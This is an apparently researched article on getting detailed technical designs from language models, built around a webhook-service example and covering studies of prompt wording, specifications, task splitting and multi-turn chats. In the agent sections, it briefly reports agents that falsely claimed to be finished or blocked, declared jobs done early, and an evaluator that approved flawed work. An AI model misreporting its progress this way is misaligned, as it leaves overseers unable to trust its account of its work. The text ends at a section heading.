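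According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps itself and asks when the answer could change the outcome, whereas earlier models more often made an assumption. The developer of a new webhook service would want those questions. The change also suggests that training can make models more likely to ask. OpenAI doesn't report how often the model asks about the right gap, which was the hard part for GPT-5.6 Sol.

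Anthropic also recommends explaining what the work is for, who needs it and what it will allow them to do. The webhook developer did part of this by mentioning the team. That detail favors a specification over an overview, but the model must still infer which decisions the team will face.

Some of the sample prompts could make technical answers less detailed if developers copied them unchanged. One from OpenAI tells the model to mention technical details only where they help illustrate an idea or the model's work. That suits a progress report, but readers of a design often need the details. A prompt from Anthropic has a better rule for this purpose: leave out details that wouldn't change what the reader does next. Under that rule, the model would keep a timeout or a retry schedule. The same Anthropic guide suggests telling the model to give a recommendation instead of an exhaustive survey,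 which addresses the lists of alternatives that the hardware engineers in Hu and colleagues' study found redundant.

The guides rarely include measurements, so their advice is best read as suggestions from people who have seen many requests fail. Both companies tell developers to test the prompts on their own tasks. Advice can also go out of date quickly. For most Claude models, Anthropic recommends asking the model to check its answer against stated criteria before finishing, and says this catches errors reliably, especially in code and math. For Opus 5, it recommends deleting such instructions because the model already checks its work and they may make it check too much.

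## Experiments that change the wording of the request

The developers offer most of their advice on wording without measurements. Researchers have tested some of it, along with tricks that users recommend to each other, such as offering the model a tip. Their results mostly concern the length and general quality of answers, and none of the experiments counted how many decisions an answer settled.

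### Asking for as much detail as possible

In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) tested the most obvious remedy, asking for more detail. They gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek reasoning model three kinds of task: explaining five topics in quantum mechanics, listing at least eight challenges in aligning AI with human values, and writing a 1,000-word analysis. The models answered each request as written, then again with a system instruction to be as detailed, exhaustive and lengthy as possible.

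| Model and task | Words by default | Words with the instruction | Keyword score of the default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, five topics | 313 | 552 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o, list of eight | 299 | 269 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o, 1,000 words | 326 | 988 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek, five topics | 152 | 414 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek, 1,000 words | 130 | 712 | 0.20 |

On the 1,000-word task, the instruction tripled the length of GPT-4o's answer, although the original request had already asked for 1,000 words. On the list task, GPT-4o stopped after five of the eight items by default, and the instruction made its answer slightly shorter. The list result is more worrying for technical work because a design request also asks for a set of distinct parts.

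The instruction usually made answers longer, but Ma and Liu scored coverage only for the default answers, so we can't tell whether the instruction brought back the missing topics and items.

The experiment has other weaknesses. It used very few prompts, and the temperature changed from 0 to about 0.7 at the same time as the instruction, so the instruction may not have caused all of the change. The coverage score mainly checked for expected keywords, and the list with three items missing still scored 0.90. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones write far more by default.

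Asking for a specific length has better evidence behind it, since LIFEBENCH tested this on 10,800 requests, but that evidence is also about length.

### Pleas, offers and threats

Some users ask the model to try harder. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and incident postmortems (reports on what went wrong in a technical failure and what to do about it). Three other models then compared pairs of texts without knowing which request had produced each one.

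Every request presented the task as a competition. When a request also ended with a plea stressing how much the result mattered, the judges preferred the resulting text in 76.8% of comparisons, excluding ties, and in 80.7% for postmortems. The postmortems also got about 66 words longer, and a separate model that compared them on specific features tended to find their follow-up actions more concrete. So a general plea may add some useful detail. But all the graders were models, and the judges tended to favor longer texts, so length could explain part of the preference.

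Offering a model an outcome it preferred had no such effect. Zhou and Ackerman had each model choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals, and used its choices to rank the outcomes. They then told the model that a sponsor would fund one of these outcomes if its text won. Texts written for a high-ranked outcome beat texts written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Texts written when the model was called "world-class" beat those written when it was called "skilled" 61.2% of the time overall, but for postmortems the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

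The best-known incentive to offer a model is money. After a social media post suggested that tips improve answers, *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested prompts that promised between $1 and $1,000 for a perfect response. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) has more recent figures, which also cover threats. For Mistral 7B, a small open model, a prompt about earning money shortened the average answer from 452 tokens to 440 and lowered the performance score slightly, from 5.11 to 5.01. A prompt about losing money lengthened the average answer to 470 tokens without improving the score. A prompt about guilt made no significant difference to length or score.

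Neither study covers the strongest current models, which might react differently. But the results give little reason to offer a model tips or threaten it, and Aider's developer had already found that emotional appeals lowered GPT-4 Turbo's scores.

### When a request for accuracy backfires

Asking a model for a particular quality can produce less of it. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) had ten models summarize scientific papers and abstracts, and checked whether the summaries drew broader conclusions than the originals. A conclusion counted as broad if it left out whom or how many it applied to, stated a finding in the present tense, or recommended an action.

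Instructing models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion in their summaries (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The table gives the number of additional broad conclusions in the summaries of 100 medical abstracts. Twenty of the abstracts already had a broad conclusion.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | "No inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
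| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

Claude was the exception, so the effect depends on the model. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't test why it occurs, but they speculate that mentioning inaccuracies made inaccuracies more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one.

The measure is strict. One abstract reported that coffee with caffeine "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats, and a summary that put this in the present tense counted as too broad, though many readers wouldn't object to it. Summarizing is also a different task from designing, so the study doesn't show whether asking for an accurate design would make it vaguer. Still, the text given to the model contained all the limiting details, and a general request to be accurate didn't keep them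 in the summary. The paper advises developers to have their software add a more concrete instruction, telling the model to report results in the past tense.

Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 also cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Ma and Liu changed the temperature by about the same amount, so the instruction may not account for their whole result.

### More facts in the same number of words

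*From Sparse to Dense* (Adams, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) describes Chain of Density, a prompt that adds detail to a summary without making it longer. It has GPT-4 write five summaries of a news article, all of about equal length. Before each rewrite, the model lists one to three specifics from the article that the summary lacks, such as names or places. It must then add them without dropping earlier ones, so it has to compress or delete general phrases.

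The average number of specifics rose from 6.4 in the first summary to 12.1 in the fifth, although both averaged 72 tokens. The first figure was artificially low because the prompt instructs the model to fill the first summary with filler. An ordinary request for a very short summary produced 8.5 specifics in 70 tokens, so the gain over that baseline was about 40%.

Readers didn't always prefer the densest version. For each of 100 articles, four of the researchers picked their favorite of the five summaries. The second version got 30.8% of the votes and the fifth, the densest, got 15.5%, although the four often disagreed. In one summary, the model mentioned a cyberattack and named the director who confirmed it in a single awkward phrase.

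The webhook answer could be rewritten in the same way, with a retry schedule replacing its last sentence, on logging and monitoring. But GPT-4 took its specifics from an article, and no article contains the retry schedule for a service that doesn't exist yet. The model would have to choose one itself, which Adams and colleagues didn't test.

### Asking the model to improve its answer

A user who gets a coarse answer can ask for a better one without saying what is wrong with the first. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much a model misses when this happens. They took answers to 500 hard questions, many of them about programming and mathematics, and had Gemini 3 Flash damage each answer in four ways. One way was to delete an essential detail. For example, a database command for deleting inactive accounts lost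 the condition that limited it to inactive ones, so it would have deleted every account.

Gemini 3 Flash then tried to improve the damaged answers. It restored 85.0% of the deleted details without any feedback, and 94.9% with a message explaining the fix. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, restored 47.5% and 79.1%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also compared weaker kinds of feedback, this time across all four types of damage:

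| Feedback | Faults repaired by Gemini 3 Flash | Gain for Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | – |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 10 points |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 17 points |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 32 points |

The last kind of feedback practically contains the answer, so it is unsurprising that it worked best. For a user who doesn't know the answer, the more useful result is that pointing to the problem worked better than just saying there was one.

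Gemini's 85.0% may look inconsistent with the tests by Ma and colleagues, where GPT-5.6 Sol missed most gaps. But many of the deleted details follow from the question. Anyone asked to delete inactive accounts knows that the command needs a condition, whereas nothing in the webhook request determines the retry schedule. Gemini 3 Flash had also done the damage itself, which may have made the faults easier for it to spot. In real conversations, where users had complained about an answer, it fixed 70% of the problems without seeing the complaint and 89% after seeing it. (The automatic scoring agreed poorly with human judgment on these.)

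Asking another model to pick the better revision is risky. In cases where Gemini 3 Flash fixed the fault only when it had feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the fixed version 54.6% of the time, and only 34% of the time when the case came from a real conversation. Revisions made without feedback changed the style more, so they could look better while the fault remained.

A request can also list the kinds of detail to add without saying which details are missing. In *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, Zhang (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter model write research ideas and then refine them. The refinement prompt told it to strengthen the method, data, comparison and measure of success, and added: "Do not merely polish wording: if the idea is vague, make it concrete." In sets of 50 ideas, no unrefined ideas passed the threshold for a strong idea. With refinement,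 between 22 and 24 passed on average, not counting duplicates.

This exaggerates the improvement. The same small model wrote, refined and judged the ideas, and the judging criteria included the details that the refinement prompt had asked for. Four other small models, which weren't told which ideas had been refined, found a clear but much smaller gain, scoring the refined ideas 6.87 out of 9 on average and the unrefined ones 5.31. The wording may not explain all of that gain, because the first prompt had already asked for a method, a dataset and a measure of success, and a second attempt might have helped by itself. No expert reviewed the ideas or tried to carry them out.

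### Naming the missing details

In *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) list "Make it better" as an ambiguous request and "Generate test cases" as an underspecified one. They recommend adding concrete criteria, such as which tool to use and which cases to cover. The paper is a survey and doesn't test this advice, but experiments with code support it.

Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, had 72 people write a short program with ChatGPT-4o. Half of them worked on a function that suggests meeting times, and the task description left rules open, such as what counts as typical working hours. A third of the participants started right away. Another third first filled in a template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest filled in a more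 demanding one, which also asked for:

- properties that must always hold
- things the program must never do
- edge cases
- rules for choosing between equally valid results

The simpler template reduced failures on hidden tests by 8.7%, and the demanding one by 47.2%. Participants who hadn't used the demanding template overestimated the correctness of their programs by about 23 percentage points.

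The headings of the demanding template closely match the categories of the hidden tests, so the template steered participants toward what the tests would check. Filling it in also made them think harder about the problem, which might have helped even without a model. The experiment is good evidence for writing down your decisions before asking for code. But because the participants made the decisions themselves, it doesn't show that a model will make good decisions if you only list what needs deciding.

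Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, varied the amount of detail in programming tasks directly. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an older open model:

| Task description | General problems solved | Parallel-computing problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the function's header | 28% | 48% |
| Original | 87% | 67% |
| Summary of up to 200 words | 92% | 80% |
| Full detail | 86% | 97% |

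Adding detail to the original description helped a lot on the harder problems but little on the general ones. The most useful additions were exact inputs and outputs, edge cases and a breakdown into steps. The 97% figure is partly a result of how the full descriptions were made, because GPT-4.1 wrote them with access to the solutions, and Zi and colleagues reworked the ones that the same model had trouble with.

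*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested prompts that stated some or all of 60 requirements across three tasks. Models often met requirements that the prompt left out, but not consistently, and their performance on those requirements was more likely to get worse when the model was updated. But putting all the requirements into one prompt lowered performance, so it's probably best to name the decisions that matter most and leave routine ones to the model.

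If the user can't name the decisions, the model can ask about them, but it may, like GPT-5.6 Sol, ask good questions only after someone has pointed out what is missing. Asking the model for questions about retries and duplicates is therefore more promising than telling it to "ask me anything you need to know".

The request could also include an example at the wanted level of detail, such as "Wait 1, 5, 15 and 60 minutes before the second to fifth attempts." None of these studies tests this for designs. It could work well because an example shows how precise the answer should be, but the model might copy the numbers.

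### The webhook request, rewritten twice

These two versions of the webhook request illustrate the difference. They are not results, and nobody has compared them. The first is a general plea:

> Design a service that delivers webhooks to our customers and retries failed deliveries. Cover delivery, retries, duplicates, storage and security. Be as detailed and exhaustive as possible. This is very important to our company, so please do your best work and leave nothing out.

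The second names the open decisions:

> Design a service that delivers webhooks to our customers and retries failed deliveries. A team will build from your answer. For each point below, make one choice and state it exactly, with numbers and units where they apply.
>
> 1. Timeout for each attempt
> 2. Status codes that count as success
> 3. Whether a retry sends the original data or the current data
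> 4. Order of events for the same customer
> 5. Which failures to retry
> 6. Wait before each retry, including any random part
> 7. When to give up
> 8. What happens to the event after that
> 9. What each identifier refers to, and whether it stays the same across retries
> 10. Where to store events, and for how long
> 11. How customers check the signature, and which parts of the message it covers
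> 12. How customers reject replayed messages
>
> If a choice depends on something I haven't told you, ask me first. Otherwise choose, and mark the choice as an assumption.

With the first version, the model still has to work out the twelve decisions, and it could satisfy the request by writing three more paragraphs about monitoring. With the second, the developer can go through the numbered items and easily spot an omission. The second version may still be too much for one request, since Vasileva's models quickly began to miss requirements. A hidden instruction to be brief could also undermine either version.

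Writing the second version takes knowledge that many users don't have. They might be able to use Onagh and Nayebi's headings instead, because the headings apply to almost any system. The headings might also bring up points that aren't among the twelve. For example, asking what the service must never do might lead the model to rule out sending one customer's data to another, and asking for edge cases might raise the question of what happens if a customer deletes their address while a retry is waiting.

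### Checking the details a model adds

Asking for exact values makes it harder for the model to leave a decision open, so it may also encourage the model to invent details. How to check a detail depends on whether it is a fact or a choice.

Claims about existing systems need a source. If the answer says that GitHub automatically retries failed webhook deliveries, the developer can check GitHub's documentation and find that this is false. Asking the model for links makes checking faster, but somebody still has to open them and find the passage, because a real page may not support the claim.

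A choice such as a 10-second timeout can't be false in this way, but it may be unsuitable, or the model may present a preference as a requirement. Marking assumptions helps separate preferences from requirements, and the developer can check whether a choice is suitable by working out its consequences. For example, with waits of 1, 5, 15 and 60 minutes between attempts, the last attempt comes a little over 81 minutes after the first, so a customer whose server is down overnight will lose events. If the same answer says that customers can recover from an overnight failure without doing anything, either the waits or that claim has to change.

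Sensible choices can also conflict. Suppose the answer uses that retry schedule and has customers reject any message over five minutes old, to protect against replays. If the service stamps each message with the time of the original event, only the first attempt and the first retry can get through. Customers' servers will reject the later retries, which go out after about 6, 21 and 81 minutes. To prevent this, the service has to put a new time on each attempt and sign it again. A checklist would show all twelve decisions as settled whichever time the service used, so the developer also needs to follow one failed delivery through the whole design.

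## Experiments that split the task into parts

A request that names all twelve webhook decisions may still be too much for one answer. The developer can instead have the model produce each part in a separate step, which is called decomposition. In experiments, mostly with older models, this has recovered a lot of missing text and some missing work, but it has also created new problems where the parts meet.

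### What separate calls can change

If a model describes a twenty-component design in 1,000 words, each component gets at most 50 words on average. If it instead writes 500 words about each component in a separate call, the full design comes to 10,000 words, and no single output is long enough to cause problems. The extra space helps only if the model fills it with design decisions rather than padding.

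Each call also has fewer requirements to meet, but that alone doesn't raise the chance of meeting them all. If each of ten independent requirements is met 90% of the time, the chance of meeting all ten is 35%, whether one call handles them all or five calls handle two each. Splitting can help if the success rate for each requirement rises in shorter requests, as it did in the tests by Harada and colleagues, or if somebody checks each part and sends back the ones that fail. Allowing one retry for the whole answer raises the chance of meeting all ten to 58%, while allowing one for each of the five parts raises it to 83%.

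Those figures depend on the check catching every failure and on a second attempt being independent of the first. Vasileva found that repeated attempts helped much less than the figures imply.

Another reason to keep calls small, according to Anthropic, is that models have a "finite attention budget". It recommends giving a model only as much useful text as the task needs. But a call can also contain too little, because one part of a design often depends on decisions made in other parts.

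### Planning a long text, then writing it in order

Bai and colleagues, who traced the 2,000-word limit to short training examples, also built AgentWrite, a method for exceeding it. The model first plans the response paragraph by paragraph, giving each a main point and a length of 200 to 1,000 words. It then writes the paragraphs in order, each in a separate call that includes the original request, the whole plan and the text written so far.

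With AgentWrite, GPT-4o's longest texts grew from about 2,000 words to about 20,000. The table shows GPT-4o's scores out of 100 on requests for longer texts, including scores for a version that wrote all the paragraphs in parallel.

| Method | Length score, 2,000–4,000 words | Quality score | Length score, over 4,000 words | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 65.5 | 93.0 | 5.6 | 85.3 |
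| AgentWrite, in order | 77.3 | 90.2 | 86.8 | 87.5 |
| AgentWrite, in parallel | 79.2 | 85.6 | 87.3 | 80.9 |

The length score is zero for a text less than a third as long as requested, so a score of 5.6 means most of the single answers were about that short. GPT-4o graded the quality of its own texts, with instructions to ignore length. It scored the AgentWrite texts about 5% higher for breadth and depth and about 2% lower for coherence and clarity. Some texts repeated earlier points or kept stopping to summarize. Writing in parallel hurt coherence more, probably because each call lacked the text from the others.

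None of these scores measures how many implementation decisions the output contains. An AgentWrite plan for the webhook service could set aside 500 words for retries without including a requirement to specify the retry schedule.

Later systems changed both steps. *Lost-in-the-Middle in Long-Text Generation* (2025) found that AgentWrite misses material in the middle of long source documents, so its own system retrieves the relevant passages and restates them for the writing step. *Beyond Outlining* (2025) replaces the fixed outline with a plan that can mix research, reasoning and writing. This suits technical design better, because working out one section often reveals a decision missing from the outline. Length alone is now a weaker reason to split a task, because GPT-6 Astra can write a 7,000-word plan in one answer.

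### Agents that stopped early

An agent is a model that runs commands and reads their output in a loop until it ends the run. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 machine-learning papers and up to 12 hours for each, and asked them to write code that reproduced the papers' results. Checklists written with the papers' authors divided the work into 8,316 requirements, each small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes.

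All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, claiming they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. They could write multi-step plans but didn't carry them out. Starace and colleagues then built a second version of the agent that couldn't end its run early, and prompted it to work piece by piece.

| Model | Score when it could stop | Score when it couldn't |
|---|---|---|
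| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

The new version helped both OpenAI models and hurt Claude, which had less to gain because it rarely stopped early. The prompts changed along with the stopping rule, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Starace and colleagues suspect that the prompts suited OpenAI's models better, and that Claude might improve if the stopping rule changed but the prompts stayed the same.

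Making an agent keep working is of limited use if it can't determine what to do next. Extra time helped o1 little, and it scored 26.0% with 36 hours instead of 12. In a comparison on four of the papers, its score mostly leveled off after the first hour, and people with doctoral training in machine learning overtook it after about a day.

### Feature lists for coding agents

An agent can take its next step from a list of unfinished work. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, describes how Claude Opus 4.5 handled requests as short as "build a clone of claude.ai". The agent tended to attempt the whole application at once and fill its context window, the amount of text it can read at one time, before finishing a feature. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that some features worked and declare the job done.

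To solve this, Anthropic had the first session expand the request into a list of more than 200 features. Each entry described a behavior, such as a button opening a new conversation, gave steps for testing it, and was marked as not yet passing. Later sessions worked incrementally and left notes for the next one. The list was in JSON, a strict data format, because the models were less likely to overwrite it, according to AI Engineer (2026).

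A feature list makes omissions visible, but only at the level of detail in its entries. Any retry schedule would satisfy "The service retries failed deliveries", while "The second attempt starts 60 seconds after the first one fails" requires a specific delay.

In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic used three agents. A planner expanded a prompt of a few sentences into a product specification, a generator built one feature at a time, and an evaluator tested the running application. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. One of these agreements listed 27 criteria for the level editor in an application for making video games.

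A single agent given the same one-sentence prompt produced a game maker in which the characters didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent version produced a game that worked but was unpolished. It took six hours and cost $200, compared with 20 minutes and $9 for the single agent, according to yx-yan's *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*. This is one pair of runs, judged by the system's developer, and a single agent with a $200 budget might have fixed the controls too.

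With Opus 4.6, Anthropic later stopped dividing the building work into stages, and the generator still worked coherently for over two hours. Anthropic kept the planner, because without one the generator started building straight away and made an application with fewer features. It also kept the evaluator, which found that a music program's record button recorded nothing. The evaluator had needed several rounds of adjustment because early versions identified real problems and then approved the work anyway.

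Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that such systems contain assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these assumptions go out of date. For instance, Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks early as it approached its context limit, so Anthropic had new sessions take over. Opus 4.5 largely didn't wrap up early.

### Whole programs from one specification

Current agents can often build an entire program without anyone dividing the work. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), agents had to write complete Python libraries from a single requirements document, and even the best passed fewer than 40% of the tests on average. Less than a year later, *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra fully solved 15 of 17 similar tasks in several programming languages.

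Those tasks came with unusually good specifications. A requirements document described normal behavior, limits and failures. An "interface contract" fixed the names, inputs, outputs and errors that other software would see, and left the internal design to the agent. For example, one program had to let its caller choose how to convert decimal numbers without changing how it read whole numbers, and the contract specified the exact function and argument. Many tasks were also based on well-known projects that the models had probably seen in training.

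A run counted as solved only if it passed every hidden test, and 134 of 306 runs did so across 18 combinations of model and agent software. Of the 121 that failed after complete testing, 95 had passed at least 90% of the tests. GPT-6 Astra's two failures passed 505 of 507 and 308 of 320. The other 51 runs never got a complete result, including 28 that ran out of time and 19 that ended without submitting anything. A final check against the specification might catch a missing rule, but it can't help a run that never submits.

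Models don't seem inclined to divide the code itself. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) found that models rebuilding programs from documentation favored putting everything in one file, unlike human programmers.

Unlike these tests, *When to Use Subagents* (2026) compares divided and undivided work, and the result depends on the task. On command-line tasks and on the Python libraries from NL2Repo-Bench, general methods for dividing work among several agents scored below a single agent. These methods looked more useful for research tasks. The paper's explanation is that pieces of code depend on each other more than parts of a research task do, so dividing them breaks more connections.

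### Giving the specification in pieces

When the work is divided among several calls, each call can have all the facts but produce only one part of the result. This differs from dividing the specification, where the user reveals the facts over several messages, as people often do in a chat. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) shows that dividing the specification can make the model's answers much worse.

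The researchers took 600 complete instructions from existing tests and split each one into "shards". The first shard gave the general goal, and each of the others added one fact. For example, they split a math problem into a question about when Jay would be ready for a snowball fight, followed by separate messages with the details: he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he needs 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes. GPT-4o proposed the shards, and the researchers reviewed and edited them.

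Fifteen models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then attempted the tasks in three ways:

- with the original instruction
- with all the shards as a list in one message
- in a conversation where a simulated user revealed at most one shard per message

Each model did this ten times per instruction, for more than 200,000 conversations in total. These are GPT-4.1's average scores out of 100:

| Task | Original instruction | All shards in one message | One shard at a time |
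|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Math problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores fell by an average of 39% when the shards came one at a time. With all the shards in one message, models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording alone can't explain the drop. Scores also fell when the shards were split across only two messages. The drop occurred even though models could try several answers in a conversation, which ended as soon as one was correct.

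A model's score in its top tenth of attempts fell by only 16%, but the gap between its good and bad attempts more than doubled. According to Laban and Hayashi, models often answered before they had all the facts, guessed the missing ones, and then relied on the wrong answer even after they were given the facts. Long answers made this worse because they contained more guesses. The two reasoning models did no better than the others, and setting the temperature to zero left most of the inconsistency.

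Repeating the facts helped somewhat. GPT-4o averaged 59.1 on four of the tasks when it received the shards one at a time, 65.3 when every message also repeated the earlier shards, and 76.6 when a final message restated all of them. It scored 90.9 when it received all the shards in one message at the start, so the earlier exchanges still lowered its score even after it had every fact.

A seventh task, translation, shows that splitting a task across several messages isn't a problem in itself. Each message added two sentences of a German document, and neither of the two models tested got worse. The models could translate those sentences without knowing what came next, but a new fact about a program can change the whole program.

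Real users may do better or worse than the simulated one, because they can notice and correct a wrong guess but may never supply all the facts. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Training can reduce the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on sharded tasks from 44.7% to 71.7%, partly by teaching it to hold back its answer mid-conversation.

Laban and Hayashi advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to "consolidate everything I've told you so far", and to take the result to a new conversation. Users should read the summary before reusing it, because the model may leave out a fact or include one of its own guesses. The same advice applies to a divided task, so the webhook developer should give every call the full set of decisions, even if it writes only one module.

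### The costs of splitting

A single combined request sometimes does better than separate ones. In *Multi-Task Inference*, Son, Baek and colleagues (2024) tested older models on 5,000 problems with two or three parts each. GPT-4 got every part right in 30.8% of problems when each part had its own request, and in 42.9% when one request contained them all. The gain was larger when one part depended on another. Combined requests also took less time. However, some of the smaller models did better with separate requests.

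Son and colleagues suggest that the next part showed the model what form the previous answer should take. This could help with designs too, since a model told that the customer has to verify a signature is more likely to specify exactly what the signature covers.

Splitting a task also uses more tokens. If AgentWrite writes twenty parts of 500 words, and each call rereads everything before it, the model reads 95,000 words of its own text to write 10,000. Token use can be high even when agents don't write long documents. *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* (2026) reports that five-agent code review systems used 42,000 to 71,000 tokens per run, and that 29–38% of this was text the receiving agents didn't use.

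If the total number of tokens is fixed, each call therefore has less to work with. *PACE* (2026) gives a simple formula for this:

tokens per call = (total tokens − overhead) / (agents × rounds)

If four agents share 100,000 tokens over two rounds, and each agent has an overhead of 5,000 tokens, each call gets 10,000 tokens. A single agent with the same overhead gets 95,000.

Many comparisons between multi-agent systems and single agents are unfair to single agents. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) points out that studies of multi-agent systems rarely hold total token use constant, so the reported gains come partly from using more tokens. When *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave both the same amount of reasoning, single agents matched or beat multi-agent systems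 on questions that require several linked steps.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models the tradeoff mathematically. Performance falls as a single agent's context gets longer, and each handoff between agents also reduces it. Splitting the task helps only if it avoids a bigger loss than the handoffs cause. A language model that performs well with long contexts therefore has less to gain from splitting, which fits Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.6.

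Handoffs between agents go wrong in fairly ordinary ways. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a project in which some agents wrote a library and others wrote its tests, but neither group had a complete description of the functions they were supposed to share. In another project, two agents kept deleting and recreating the same temporary folder. Agents also failed to pass on requirements, or passed on more text than the next agent could use.

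Testing the parts separately doesn't catch every failure. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) studied code changes that worked individually but broke when combined. Agents that were told about the other change still averaged 0.13 failures per run when that change affected what a function returned.

Requirements that apply to the whole design are easy to miss because they belong to no single part. For example, a long retry schedule can conflict with a five-minute limit on message age, but a prompt for only the retry code doesn't lead the model to check for that. Mismatches between separately written parts also occur in ordinary chats.

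### The webhook service in four modules

The developer can get most of the benefit by making the shared decisions before splitting up the task. Nobody has tested the following procedure on this service, but each step addresses a failure seen in the experiments.

In one request, the developer asks the model to list every decision that would lead two teams to build different services if it were left open. The developer then adds any of the twelve decisions the model missed, since models often overlook gaps.

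Suppose the developer settles the twelve decisions in the table by taking the first choice for each. Somebody then has to check the choices against each other before going on. During this check, the developer should notice that each retry needs a new time and signature.

Anthropic told its planner to avoid detailed technical instructions, because a mistake in them would spread to everything built from them. That is a good reason to specify only what the team or the customers will notice, and to let the model choose the internal structure.

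**Write the modules against stated interfaces.** Four modules are enough here:

| Module | Decisions it carries out | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store | 3, 9, 10 | Customer, event type, data | Event identifier |
| Scheduler | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Event identifier, result of the last attempt | Time of the next attempt, "delivered" or "failed" |
| Sender | 1, 9, 11, 12 | Event identifier, stored data, address, secret | Status code, "timeout" or "network error" |
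| Customer's library | 9, 11, 12 | Message, secret | "Accept", "duplicate" or "reject" |

Each call gets all twelve decisions and all four interfaces, followed by instructions for one module. For the sender, these could be:

> Write only the sender. Do not change the decisions or the interfaces above. If something you need is missing or two of them conflict, stop and tell me. For each attempt, take the current time in whole seconds since January 1, 1970 (UTC). Join that number, a period and the exact bytes of the message body, in that order, and sign the result with HMAC-SHA256 using the customer's secret. Send the time, the signature and the event identifier as headers. Return the result of the attempt and let the scheduler decide whether to retry.

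(HMAC-SHA256 is a standard way to compute a code from a message and a shared secret.)

The instructions need this much detail about time. If they said only "sign the current time", the sender might use milliseconds while the customer's library reads the value as seconds. Every message would then appear to come from tens of thousands of years in the future. A check that rejects messages more than five minutes old would never reject anything, so it would not protect against replays. Both modules could still pass their own tests, and deliveries would appear to work.

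A current coding agent could probably write all four modules in one session, and the results on whole programs suggest that this is the better choice for a service this small. The decisions and interfaces are just as useful in a single session. Separate calls make more sense in a chat window, with a weaker model, or when different people will review the modules.

After joining the parts, the developer finds the code that carries out each of the twelve decisions and a test that would fail if the code did something else. One test can cover several decisions. In this test, a server verifies each message with the customer's library, answers the first four attempts with a 503 error, and accepts the fifth. Meanwhile, the test changes the original record in the database. The attempts should start about 0, 1, 6, 21 and 81 minutes after the event. Each should have the same identifier and the original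 data, but a new timestamp and signature. Every message should pass the library's checks for a valid signature and a recent enough timestamp.

Other tests have to cover what that one leaves out:

- A server that takes 11 seconds to answer should count as a timeout.
- A 404 error should end delivery without a retry.
- After five failures, the customer should be able to request the event again, until the store deletes it on day 30.
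- A copy of a message sent six minutes later should be rejected.

The decision not to guarantee any order has no code to test, so the developer has to check that the customer's documentation mentions it.

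## Chat logs in which a follow-up brings back the same answer

A developer who finds no retry schedule in the webhook answer will probably send a follow-up asking for one. The reply can fail to add anything in three ways:

- The model repeats its earlier text word for word.
- The model rewords the text without adding content. "Exponential backoff" might become "progressively longer waits", which still leaves the schedule open.
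- The model presents the reply as a more detailed version, but it settles no more decisions than before.

A program can detect verbatim repetition by comparing the two texts, but somebody has to check whether a reworded answer adds any implementation detail. Repetition is most likely to mislead when the second answer includes a false claim that it adds detail, because a user who believes the claim has no reason to compare the two answers.

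### Repeated answers in coding chats

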